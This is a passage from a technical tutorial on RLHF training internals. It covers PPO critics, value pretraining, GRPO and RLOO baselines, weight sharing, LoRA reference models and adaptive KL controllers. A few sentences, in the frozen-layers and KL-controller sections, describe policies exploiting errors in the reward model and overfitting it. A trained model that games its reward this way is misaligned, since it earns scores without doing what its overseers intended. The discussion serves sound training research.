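The critic learns from the same responses as the policy. Its target at each token is the advantage plus the old prediction, G_t = A_t + V_t. In the example at λ = 1, the targets are 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305, which are the rewards remaining at each token. The loss is half the squared error, ½(V − G)², and the program treats G as a constant so that the update moves the prediction toward the target.

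Squared error suits the critic because predicting the average minimises it. If half the continuations of a text earn 1 and half earn 0, the best prediction is 0.5, which is also the expected reward needed to compute the advantage. Squared error also fixes the level of the predictions, so they include the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt.

Many implementations clip the critic's loss in much the same way as PPO clips the policy's:

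loss = ½ max[(V − G)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − G)²].

Suppose the old prediction is 0.30, the target is 0.90 and ε is 0.2. When the new prediction reaches 0.55, its squared error is 0.12, but the clipped prediction of 0.50 gives 0.16. The loss uses the larger error, which comes from the clipped term. That term is constant, so its gradient is zero and this batch stops raising the prediction. If the prediction had fallen to 0.05, the unclipped error would be larger and the gradient would still correct it. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that clipping prevents the critic from moving too far from its earlier predictions in one update. The limit is in units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. At ε = 0.2, a critic that is 2 points too low would need roughly ten batches to reach the target.

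The value head's starting weights also matter. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's 2019 code sets them all to zero, whereas it starts the reward head with random weights. Every value prediction therefore starts at 0. This is a sensible first guess because the code normalises scores to average 0 over the reference model's responses, and the policy begins as a copy of that model, so the penalty is initially zero. If the entries of the transformer's vector have a typical size of 1, random weights like the reward head's would give predictions with a standard deviation of about 1. That is as large as the spread of the scores, so the first advantages would contain about as much noise as signal.

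Before the policy update, most code also whitens the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Whitening the three advantages in the example at λ = 0.95 gives 1.33, −0.24 and −1.09, though in practice the program computes the mean and standard deviation over all the tokens in a batch or minibatch. Lambert explains that whitening keeps the size of the gradient stable, since batches with unusually high or low rewards could otherwise produce outsized updates. Because all the advantages share one divisor, whitening keeps the balance between score and penalty, which GRPO's separate divisor for each prompt can upset.

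OpenAI's code whitens the token rewards as well, but then adds the original mean back. If the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a reward of 0 becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.5 + 0.1 = −0.1, so each extra token with a reward of 0 lowers the total by 0.1. This made no difference in the style tasks, where every response had 24 tokens, but it would favour short responses in a system where lengths vary.

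Lambert lists several bugs in this part of the code that let a run continue while the model learns the wrong thing, such as training the critic on padding, or placing the score at the last position in a padded batch instead of at the last token the policy wrote. He recommends watching the critic's loss, which should fall during training.

### Starting from the reward model

Many later systems start the critic as a copy of the reward model. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by RLHF*, a guide to the company's training software, recommends this so that the critic gives useful feedback early in training. Lambert traces the convention to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and notes that the open model Tülu 3 followed it. He says that starting instead from the supervised fine-tuned language model with a randomly initialised head takes fewer resources but makes early training unstable.

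A critic has to make predictions from partial responses, but the reward model it is copied from was trained only on its output at the end of complete ones. On the Reddit summary described earlier, the copied critic would predict −4.87 near the start and −1.83 on the last word, for a response that went on to earn 0.65. At λ = 1, the token after the first prediction would have an advantage of 5.52, and the closing question mark, which follows the second, would have an advantage of 2.48. Both tokens would look like excellent choices, even if the summary was only average for this policy.

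Yuan and colleagues found that this bias can ruin training on long chains of reasoning. When they applied ordinary PPO to competition mathematics, responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell. The reward came from a program that checks the final answer and is unlikely to favour short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantages. The advantages were strongly related to token position, and the earliest tokens had the largest positive bias. They conclude that the policy learned to favour early tokens over later ones and stopped before it had reasoned its way to an answer. Whitening would make this worse, because subtracting the average advantage leaves the late tokens of a long response with negative advantages, and the update then makes those tokens less likely.

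Their remedy is value pretraining, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change:

1. A fixed policy, such as the supervised fine-tuned model, keeps generating responses, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward at each token, using λ = 1.
2. This continues until the critic's predictions are good enough, judged by its loss and by explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for.
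3. The program saves the critic and loads it at the start of every later run.

The paper's requirement that both measures reach "sufficiently low values" must be a slip in the case of explained variance, which, as usually defined, rises toward 1 as the critic improves. Lambert describes a similar warm-up as common practice. A more direct check is to sample many continuations of the same partial response and compare their average reward with the critic's prediction, though this requires a lot of extra generation.

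### Rewards thousands of tokens away

Pretraining gives the critic a good start, but λ can still prevent it from learning properly during the run. At λ = 0.95, a reward at the end of a response has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 steps earlier. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions. For the first token, the final reward's weight would be 31% in a 24-token response like those in Ziegler's style tasks, but about 5 × 10^−23 in a response of 1,000 tokens.

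With so little direct signal, information about the final reward has to spread backward through the critic's predictions, about 20 tokens per update on average. A network may generalise faster, but until it does, the early targets mostly repeat the critic's errors. Yuan and colleagues add that training a network toward its own predictions tends to be unstable, whereas at λ = 1 the critic learns to predict the rewards that followed.

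They therefore use two values of λ. The critic is trained with λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength. The policy is trained with λ = 0.95, which reduces noise in the advantages and lets it learn faster. Yuan and colleagues argue that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation removes the prediction just before each token, which is a baseline that adds no bias, but later predictions remain in the advantage when λ is below 1, so an inaccurate critic would still bias the policy. The separate λ should help by making the critic more accurate.

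The combined method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), raised the score on AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0. The test used questions from the two most recent years, and the training set included those from all earlier competitions. Yuan and colleagues also removed each change in turn and found that both were essential. The ordinary PPO run had collapsed, so the result is strong evidence that the critic caused the collapse, but it does not measure how much a good critic adds to a method that already works.

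*VAPO* (2025), also from the company ByteDance, builds on VC-PPO. It keeps value pretraining and λ = 1 for the critic, but makes the policy's λ depend on the length of the response, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl),

where α is a constant. The reasoning is that a fixed λ suits only one length, because short responses suffer more from noise and long ones from the critic's errors. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which this formula sets equal to αl. With α = 0.05, for example, a 400-token response gets λ = 0.95 and a 10,000-token response gets 0.998. In the longer response, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier at 82% of its strength instead of 0.6%.

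The formula extends each advantage over a fixed share of the response, but the final reward still has almost no direct effect on the first token's advantage. Its weight there is about e^(−1/α), or 2 × 10^−9 at α = 0.05, for any long response. The advantages of early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic, so VAPO needs the critic to be accurate over long distances. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, questions how accurate a critic can be in reasoning tasks. It calls for better value estimates in symbolic domains and a theoretically optimal way to adapt credit assignment.

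### Baselines without a critic

RLOO and GRPO use no critic and compute their baseline from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian and others promoted RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) for RLHF in 2024. It leaves each response's own score out of that response's baseline, which keeps the baseline independent of the response and the gradient unbiased. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced the same year, includes that score and also divides by the group's standard deviation.

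Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO and RLOO advantages are the same apart from a constant factor, as Lambert shows. GRPO includes the response's own score in the average, which multiplies each advantage by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of responses. The division makes a larger difference. If one of 16 responses is correct, its advantage is 1.00 in RLOO and 3.87 in GRPO. If eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.53 in RLOO and 1.00 in GRPO. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on prompts where nearly every response succeeds or nearly every one fails. Lambert calls this a bias, but notes that removing it has a drawback, because the one correct answer to a very hard problem may be especially worth learning from.

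Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, Lambert puts the weights of each of the four networks at about 14 GB. Dropping the critic saves more than that, because training it also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's records. Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight, which take another 56 GB at 32-bit precision. Dropping the critic also removes the need to initialise it or warm it up, and avoids bias from its faulty predictions.

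In exchange, the program has to generate several responses to every prompt, and it learns nothing from the scores when they are all equal. It also gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the policy solves a problem 60% of the time. In one attempt it makes a sign error that cuts its chance of success to 5%, then writes another 400 tokens and gets the answer wrong. If the chance of success is otherwise steady and the critic is perfect, the advantages are as follows.

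| Token | Group average as baseline | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens before the error | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.003 |
| The error | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| 100 tokens after the error | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

With the group average as the baseline, every token in a failed response gets the same negative advantage, even if only one step was wrong. The sound tokens before the error also appear in successful attempts, where their advantage is 0.40. Over many samples, the 60% of attempts that succeed at 0.40 cancel the 40% that fail at −0.60, so these tokens are not penalised on average. The lack of credit for single tokens therefore slows learning but does not bias it.

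At λ = 1, the tokens before the error get as much blame as the error itself, even with a perfect critic. Only the lower λ singles out the mistake, by relying on the critic's later predictions. The critic's main benefit therefore depends on the predictions that are hardest to get right in a long response.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why the group average works as well as it does. They rewrite the gradient for one prompt as an average over all pairs of responses, in which each pair contributes

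½ (r₁ − r₂)(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

Each pair therefore shifts probability from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one. An average over pairs is called a U-statistic, and its error has two parts. The first equals the error from subtracting the true average reward for the prompt, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of responses. The second comes from estimating that average, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/G². Noise in the baseline adds a third to the variance of each advantage with four responses per prompt, but only 1.6% with 64, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*.

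When the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and Zhou and colleagues show that an intermediate group size is best. They also prove that, for large groups, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a lower error, provided that a response's reward is unrelated to the squared length of its gradient. A critic used only to predict the average reward for each prompt would therefore waste memory. The theorem does not cover critics that make a new prediction at each token, so it does not settle whether credit for single tokens is worth the memory.

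*VAPO* argues that a critic is worth training because one wrong step can ruin a long solution, and a critic can locate such steps with less noise and apply what it learns from one response to others. The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. *VAPO* reports a score of 60.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and about 50 for DAPO, a leading critic-free method, in the same experimental setting. Training took 5,000 steps, fewer than DAPO needed, and no run crashed.

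Some of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO may come from changes other than the critic. VAPO uses DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens, but it also samples several responses per prompt, as GRPO does, and adds a loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. The competition has only 30 problems, so ten points amount to three problems. Still, the comparison shows that a pretrained critic can compete with a group average on long reasoning. Most newer methods nevertheless do without a critic. Of the six policy-gradient algorithms that Lambert compares, including two from 2025 for very large models, only PPO requires one.

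## Shared networks, separate critics and frozen layers

A critic can use some of the policy's weights instead of being a second full-size network. The reference model and even the reward model can also use some of these weights. People call all of these designs "sharing", but they save different amounts of memory and fail in different ways. In the table, the trunk is the stack of transformer layers below a network's output head.

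| Design | What the networks have in common | What happens to it during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value head on one trunk | The whole trunk | The policy loss and the value loss both change it |
| Policy and reward model on one trunk | The whole trunk | The policy loss and the comparison loss both change it |
| Critic copied from the reward model | Starting weights only | The critic trains separately and the reward model stays frozen |
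| Policy and reference model on shared frozen layers | The lower layers | Nothing changes them |

### Counting the memory

Training with 16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. OpenAI used 16-bit weights and Adam to train InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter network needs about 112 GB to train and 14 GB when frozen. These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a program stores while it processes a batch.

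| Set-up | Trained | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 224 GB | 28 GB | 252 GB |
| Policy and value head on one trunk | 112 GB | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| The same, training only the top quarter of the layers | 28 GB | 28 GB | 56 GB |
| One frozen model with small adapters for policy and critic | 10 GB | 14 GB | 24 GB |

In the third row, the frozen part consists of the lower three quarters of the policy (10.5 GB), an untouched copy of the top quarter for the reference model (3.5 GB) and the reward model (14 GB). This setup uses 84 GB less than the second row. Training fewer weights saves 73.5 GB, and sharing the lower layers between the policy and the reference model saves the other 10.5 GB. The adapters in the last row come from a method called LoRA, covered below.

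Besides sharing networks, another way to fit large models is to distribute them across GPUs, which reduces the memory each GPU needs but leaves the total unchanged. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source framework, does this and handles models of more than 70 billion parameters.

### Two losses on one trunk

Ziegler and colleagues put the value head on the policy itself. Such a network minimises a combined loss,

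L = L_policy + c × L_value,

where c is the value-loss coefficient. The token-prediction head responds only to the policy loss and the value head only to the value loss, but every weight in the trunk responds to both. Suppose that, for one trunk weight, the policy loss calls for a step of +2 and the value loss for a step of −5. At c = 1 the weight moves by −3, which is the wrong direction for the policy. At c = 0.1 it moves by +1.5, but the value loss then has only a tenth of its former influence on the features that the value head depends on.

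The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards. The value head computes V = w·h, where h is the trunk's output vector and w is the head's weights, so the gradient of the value loss with respect to h is proportional to (V − G)w, where G is the target. Doubling every reward doubles the error and, once the head has adjusted, doubles w too, which makes this gradient four times as large. The policy loss does not change, because whitening rescales the advantages. A coefficient that worked with one reward model can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

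The same formula shows a benefit of starting the value head at zero, as OpenAI's 2019 code does. While w is zero, the value loss cannot change the trunk, and its influence grows only as the head learns. With a random initial head, errors in the value predictions would alter the pretrained layers from the first update.

OpenAI's next paper on summarisation, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), nevertheless dropped the shared trunk. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, each with a critic of the same size that shared none of its weights. They wanted to stop the critic's updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison of the two designs, separate networks earned clearly more reward.

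That comparison measured the reward model's score, not human preference. Separate networks also let Stiennon and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the reward model, but it is unclear from their paper whether the critic in the comparison started this way. If it did, part of the gain may have come from this initialisation. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the work, also started the critic from the reward model and cite earlier evidence that doing so improves the first policy updates and reduces drift. However, Yuan and colleagues found that it can do harm in long reasoning.

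InstructGPT also had a separate critic. OpenAI trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and gave all of them the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic that began as a copy of it. According to the paper, OpenAI decided against 175-billion-parameter reward models because their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for a critic, although they could reach a lower loss on held-out data. A reward model and critic of that size would also have needed much more compute, and in early experiments the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies. Keeping both networks the same for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

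Sharing a trunk saves little memory when the critic is small. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest InstructGPT policy needs 2,800 GB to train and its critic needs 96 GB. Putting the value head on the policy would have saved only about 3% of the total, whereas a critic as large as the policy would have needed another 2,800 GB. A separate critic can also have its own learning rate. OpenAI used 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic with the two smaller policies and 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the largest.

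### Stopping the value gradient at the trunk

A program can keep the shared trunk and still prevent interference by treating the trunk's output as a constant when it computes the value loss. The value head then learns from the trunk's vectors without changing them. This needs almost no extra resources, but it limits the critic to what a linear layer can compute from features shaped by the policy loss.

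Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, looked for a way to avoid this loss. They worked with Procgen, a set of 16 video games, where sharing features between the policy and the critic is critical to good performance. Their method, PPG, alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the policy and the critic are separate networks and train with PPO for a number of rounds. The program stores the states and the critic's targets.
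2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the policy network learns to predict the stored targets, which teaches the policy's trunk features that are useful for predicting reward. A KL term keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were just before the phase. The critic also trains further on the stored data.

The extra value head serves only to shape the trunk, and its predictions are never used to compute advantages. The KL term resembles the RLHF penalty but measures distance from the policy at the end of the last policy phase, not from π_ref.

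PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned version of PPO in nearly every game. The experiments also showed another drawback of a shared trunk: the policy and the critic have to take about the same number of passes over each batch. PPO worked best with three passes. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the policy's passes separately, one was nearly always enough, but extra training on the value targets kept helping up to about six passes. They infer that PPO's extra passes helped only the critic. Performance fell when the auxiliary phases came too often, so the KL term did not remove all the interference.

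PPG's two networks need about twice as many parameters as PPO's shared network, so the researchers also tried PPG with a single network. They stopped the value gradient at the last shared layer during the policy phase and let it through during the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well as the original. They had worried that the critic would learn poorly while it could not change the shared layers, and they think the full gradient in the auxiliary phase prevented this. The result therefore does not show that a value head would work well if its gradient never reached the shared layers.

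Later work on video games kept the two networks. *DNA* (2022) trains the policy, trains the critic and then transfers the critic's knowledge to the policy, using a separate optimiser and settings for each step. It says this is needed because noise is high in policy learning and lower in value learning. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes PPG as a solution to the problems of shared parameters.

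These results may not carry over fully to language models. The Procgen networks learned from images, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this is why shared features mattered so much, since sharing is often unnecessary when inputs are simpler. A pretrained language model already has useful features, as does a critic copied from a reward model, so sharing probably helps each of them less. It is also riskier for the policy, because a badly scaled value loss can damage the useful features already in its trunk.

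*GrowMTP* (September 2026) shows how severe the damage can be, though with a different kind of head. It trains a draft head, which guesses several upcoming tokens to speed up generation, while reinforcement learning updates the language model. Each run trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base for 200 steps. When the draft head's loss could change the rest of the network, the head scored highest on the paper's measure of drafting, but the model's quality on held-out problems fell to zero in both domains tested. Stopping the gradient at the trunk prevented this collapse, and generation was still 1.29 and 1.17 times as fast as with a frozen head. A value head has a different loss and might do less harm. But the experiment shows that an auxiliary head can improve on its own measure while the policy fails, so a falling value loss is not enough to show that a shared trunk is undamaged.

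### Sharing frozen layers with the reference model

The policy and the reference model can share any layers that stay frozen during training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's paper on the Sparrow chatbot, used this "hydra" design to hold five models in memory, which shared one pretrained trunk and trained only their top layers. Sparrow had separate reward models for people's preferences and for breaches of specific rules, so it needed more networks than the usual four.

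Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, brought the design to an open-source library. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The program chooses a layer at which to split the starting model and freezes everything below it.
2. It makes a copy of the layers above the split. The copy stays frozen and serves as the top of the reference model, while the original layers train as the top of the policy.
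3. For each response, the lower layers run once and pass their output to both tops.
4. Each top gives its log-probabilities, and the difference between them supplies the KL penalty.
5. The policy loss updates only the policy's top layers.

If only the top 8 layers of a 32-layer model are trained, scoring a response under both the policy and the reference model takes 32 + 8 = 40 layers of computation instead of 64. The two models share the 24 frozen layers below, so the reference model is still exact. If training changed any of those shared layers, the reference model would change too, and the penalty would no longer measure how far the policy has drifted from its starting point.

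The policy and value losses can still interfere with each other in a hydra model. If the value head sits on the policy's trained layers, as in the 56 GB set-up, both losses change those layers. Giving the critic its own trained copy of the top quarter of the layers would avoid this but raise the total to 84 GB.

Havrilla and colleagues tested how many layers they could freeze when training models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a simple sentiment task. At every size, the policy could reach its maximum reward with about half its layers frozen. Freezing all but two layers lowered the reward, especially for the larger models. The researchers speculate that large models learn most task-specific features in their middle layers. Freezing layers reduced the larger models' memory use by nearly 50% without any loss of reward. Using the byte counts above, freezing half the layers reduces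 the memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model from 126 GB to 70 GB, a similar saving of 44%.

Partial training also worked on tasks harder than sentiment. On a helpfulness dataset, people compared policies that had only eight layers trained with the supervised models they started from. They preferred the tuned policies' answers at least 60% of the time, for models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, the two largest policies won more than 70% of comparisons. Neither test included a policy with all its layers trained, so these results do not show how freezing the other layers affected performance.

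### Recovering the reference model from LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes every original weight and trains small additions. A linear layer normally computes Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and x is the input. With LoRA it computes

Wx + BAx,

where W stays fixed and only A and B train. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 128, A has 128 rows and B has 128 columns, so together they contain 1.05 million. At a rank of 1 they contain 8,192. B starts at zero, which means the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

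Switching the adapter off removes BAx and leaves the original model. The program can therefore compute π_ref's log-probabilities by running the policy again without its adapter, instead of keeping a separate reference model in memory. This works only if the frozen weights are those of the intended reference. If supervised fine-tuning also used LoRA, the program has to merge that adapter into W before reinforcement learning starts. Otherwise, switching off the adapter gives the model from before supervised fine-tuning, and the penalty pulls the policy toward that model.

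*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used this method for two pairs of networks. The policy without its adapter serves as the reference model, and because the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, it can serve as the reward model when its adapter is removed. This left two full models in memory instead of four and reduced memory use by about 20% with no loss of performance.

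Their Hydra-PPO goes further and keeps a single full model with two heads, one for predicting tokens and one for scoring responses. Separate adapters turn it into the policy or the critic, and with both off it serves as the reference and reward models. A third version, Joined Hydra-PPO, uses one adapter for both the policy and the critic. The researchers measured speed and memory use on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 GB GPUs, and had GPT-4 compare the methods' answers. The win rates are averages over four datasets for Llama and two for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model.

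| | LoRA-PPO | Hydra-PPO | Joined Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full models in memory | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapters | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Memory for weights and training state | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB | 14.3 GB |
| Total GPU memory | 68.0 GB | 71.1 GB | 67.9 GB |
| Responses per batch on each GPU | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Seconds per sample | 18.75 | 6.47 | 5.01 |
| Win rate, Llama 7B | 50.7% | 55.5% | 46.5% |
| Win rate, OPT 1.3B | 56.6% | 52.3% | 47.5% |

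Total memory is about the same in each column because the researchers used the freed space for larger batches, which explain the gain in speed. Generating and scoring responses took 17.23 seconds per sample with LoRA-PPO and 4.88 with Hydra-PPO, while the updates took about 1.5 seconds with either. The activations for four responses took more than 50 GB, over three times as much as the weights, so a memory count that leaves out activations is a poor guide to whether a run will fit on a GPU. PPO without LoRA did not fit, and Santacroce and colleagues estimate it would need 220 GB per GPU.

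Joining the policy and the critic reduced performance. Joined Hydra-PPO started from the same model as Hydra-PPO and finished 9 points lower on Llama and 5 points lower on OPT. It was also highly unstable, and the researchers needed several attempts to find settings that worked. The joined version was about a point better on a collection of assistant-style datasets, but its win rate was 43% against Hydra-PPO's 62% on Reddit summaries, and 40% against 55% on StackExchange questions. On StackExchange, policies trained with Joined Hydra-PPO or LoRA-PPO often learned to repeat their answers, but those trained with Hydra-PPO did not.

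The joined version also had half as many trainable weights, so interference may not explain the whole gap. Still, Hydra-PPO's policy and critic share more than 90% of their weights and trained about as stably as LoRA-PPO. Sharing weights causes problems when two losses train them, but not when they are frozen.

LoRA-PPO and Hydra-PPO are harder to compare because they started from different models. Hydra-PPO was better on Llama and worse on OPT. The researchers credit a better reward model for the Llama result and suspect that OPT was too small to combine text generation and scoring in one network.

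### The reward model and the policy on one trunk

The idea of training a single network as both policy and reward model goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who tried it several times without success. They hoped that reinforcement learning would give the reward model more language training and help keep it strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit its mistakes. Sharing a trunk would also avoid a separate pass through the reward model.

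The problem was the imbalance in data between the two tasks. The researchers had at most 60,000 human labels but 2 million episodes of policy training, or at least 33 episodes per label. The policy also took four passes over each batch. If the comparison loss gets only one pass through the labels, the policy's updates overwrite what the shared trunk has learned about scoring. Repeating the labels often enough to prevent this makes the reward model memorise them. The researchers kept the two networks separate and left the problem to future work.

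Santacroce and colleagues avoided the imbalance by training both heads before reinforcement learning begins. In each comparison, the model learns to write the preferred response and to score it above the rejected one:

loss = L_text + 0.1 × L_comparison.

Each pair trains both heads, so neither task has far more data than the other. During PPO the whole network is frozen and only the adapters change, so training the policy cannot damage the reward model. The method requires comparison data even for the supervised stage. When labellers have ranked several responses, it uses only pairs that include the best one, because the text loss would otherwise train the model to imitate inferior answers.

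On Llama, the combined model generated text about as well as one trained only on text, with average win rates of 48.5% and 48.6%. On OPT, the combined model did worse, at 43.5% against 49.1%. Joint training of this kind therefore seems feasible for a large enough model. However, it does not fulfil the original hope, because the reward model no longer learns while the policy trains and so cannot get stronger as the policy improves.

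### Do frozen layers replace the KL penalty?

Havrilla and colleagues report that freezing layers also reduces the KL divergence from the starting model, which makes the penalty less necessary and in some cases allowed them to remove it. If this were generally true, training would not require a reference model or a choice of β. However, the paper gives no KL figures for the claim, and there is reason to doubt that freezing layers can replace the penalty.

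Training only the token-prediction head can still move a model far from the reference model. In Llama 7B this layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. If the trunk's vectors, h, all point partly in some common direction u, adding a multiple of u to one token's weights raises that token's logit at every position. Where the reference model gives the token a probability of 1 in 10,000, raising its logit by about 14 makes the probability 99%. The KL divergence is then 9.1 nats at each such position and about 217 nats over 24 tokens, compared with Ziegler's target of 10 nats for a whole response. Because the change affects only one token's weights, a rank-1 adapter on that layer could make it too.

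Freezing therefore limits what the policy can compute, but not how far its probabilities can move. With everything below the final layer frozen, the policy cannot learn a distinction that is missing from h, even a useful one, but it can still learn to output the same unlikely word every time. The KL penalty instead lets the policy learn any function, but reduces its reward for each nat of drift, whatever caused it.

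The experiments in the *trlX* paper also suggest this. On the sentiment task, rank-1 LoRA reached the maximum reward, and it trained only 0.03% of the weights in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training so few weights may also be enough to exploit a flaw in the reward. On the helpfulness dataset, with all but eight layers frozen and β at 0.005, the policy heavily overfitted the reward model if training ran too long or the penalty was too weak, so the researchers had to stop training early. They advise that the penalty can be relaxed on that dataset but is important for summaries.

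Freezing layers may still reduce drift in practice. With the same learning rate and number of steps, a policy with fewer trainable weights may change more slowly, much as it would with a lower learning rate. To show that freezing does more than this, an experiment would have to compare partly frozen and fully trainable policies at the same reward and find less drift in the partly frozen ones.

Freezing also removes much of the practical reason for dropping the penalty. A separate reference model for a 7-billion-parameter policy takes 14 GB. If only the top quarter of the policy is trained, the reference needs a copy of just that quarter, which takes 3.5 GB. With LoRA, the reference needs no extra memory for weights, only a second pass over each response.

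## Adaptive penalties and moving reference models

A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence from the reference model, but the policy can still drift by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. This made the runs hard to compare, since a policy that has drifted further has usually also gained more reward. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL in advance and adjusted β during training to reach it.

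### The adaptive KL controller

After each batch, the program estimates the KL divergence from the reference model and computes

error = clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

Suppose β is 0.15, the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 12. The error, KL/target − 1, is 1, which is clipped to 0.2, so β grows by 2% to 0.153. If the KL stayed at 12, β would double in 35 of the roughly 1,950 updates in a run. At a KL of 6.3 the error is only 0.05, and doubling would take 139 updates. The clip applies above 7.2 nats and below 4.8, so a KL of 60 raises β no faster than a KL of 8.

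OpenAI's released code replaces the constant 0.1 with n_steps/horizon. For the two style tasks, Huang and colleagues list a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. If n_steps is the number of responses in a batch, 1,024, the ratio is 0.1024, close to the paper's 0.1. The code therefore ties the controller's speed to the number of responses rather than the number of updates. With a batch of 512, the size Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, each update to β would be half as large, but there would be twice as many updates for the same number of responses.

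Huang and colleagues say the controller measures KL from the previous policy, but the paper measures it from the original language model. KL from the previous policy would also be far too small for the target of 6. When Huang and colleagues reran OpenAI's code, two passes of training moved the policy by only about 0.0004 nats per token, or 0.009 nats for a 24-token response, so the controller would lower β at every update. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) adopts the same rule, measures KL from the initial model, and generally uses 0.2 instead of 0.1, so β can change by up to 4% per update.

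### A budget instead of a price

Once the controller settles, it solves a different problem from training with a fixed β: maximise the average score, subject to KL(π, π_ref) ≤ D, where D is the target. The standard method for such problems adds a charge for exceeding the limit,

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β [KL(π, π_ref) − D],

and looks for the β at which the best policy uses exactly D nats. In this role β is called a Lagrange multiplier. Since βD does not depend on the policy, the best policy for any given β is the same reweighted reference model as before. With a fixed β, one chooses the price and the drift follows. With a target, one chooses the drift and the price follows.

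At the solution, β equals the score that one more nat of KL would add. For the bell-curve scores considered earlier, with standard deviation s, the best gain from D nats is s√(2D), so one more nat adds about s/√(2D). With s = 1 and a target of 6 nats, the gain is 3.46 and β is 0.29. Doubling the scale of the scores while leaving β at 0.29 raises the optimal policy's KL from 6 to 24 nats. A controller with a 6-nat target would instead double β and arrive at the original policy. A KL target is therefore easier than β to carry over from one reward model to another.

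The KL target also makes comparisons fairer. To find out how many labels a reward model needs, Ziegler and colleagues simulated labels from a known reward, with five seeds per setting and a target of 8 nats in every run. Without a common target, a difference between runs could have come from drift instead of the labels. With 20,000 to 60,000 labels, training the policy on the learned reward model worked nearly as well as training it directly on the known reward.

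The drawback is that the controller pushes the KL divergence up to the target as well as down to it. With a fixed β, the optimal policy stops moving away from the reference model once another nat of KL would add less than β to the reward. The controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target, even if the last few nats add almost nothing to the score or come from exploiting an error in the reward model.

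### When β responds too late

Every run begins with a KL of zero, so the error starts at −0.2 and β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to approach the target, β falls from 0.15 to 0.02 in that time, and the policy will probably overshoot. Even rising at the maximum rate, β would then take about 100 more updates to return to 0.15.

The delay arises because β reflects the sum of all past errors, with each update changing the logarithm of β by about 0.1 times the error, while the policy takes many updates to respond to a new β. As a simple model, suppose that the optimal KL is proportional to 1/β² and that each update closes 1% of the gap between the logarithms of the actual and optimal KL. Small deviations from the target then oscillate with a period of about 140 updates, and each cycle is about half the size of the one before. The KL therefore has time to settle in a run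 of 1,950 updates but not in one of 200.

Huang and colleagues saw a spike of this kind in their reproduction. With the larger GPT-2 XL model, the KL reached 17.5 nats in one run on the sentiment task, where they list a target of 6. They attribute the spike to the optimiser, because PyTorch's version of Adam made much more aggressive early updates than the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's code. A controller that can change the penalty coefficient by at most 2% per update could do little about such a sudden jump.

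### Targets out of reach and bad measurements

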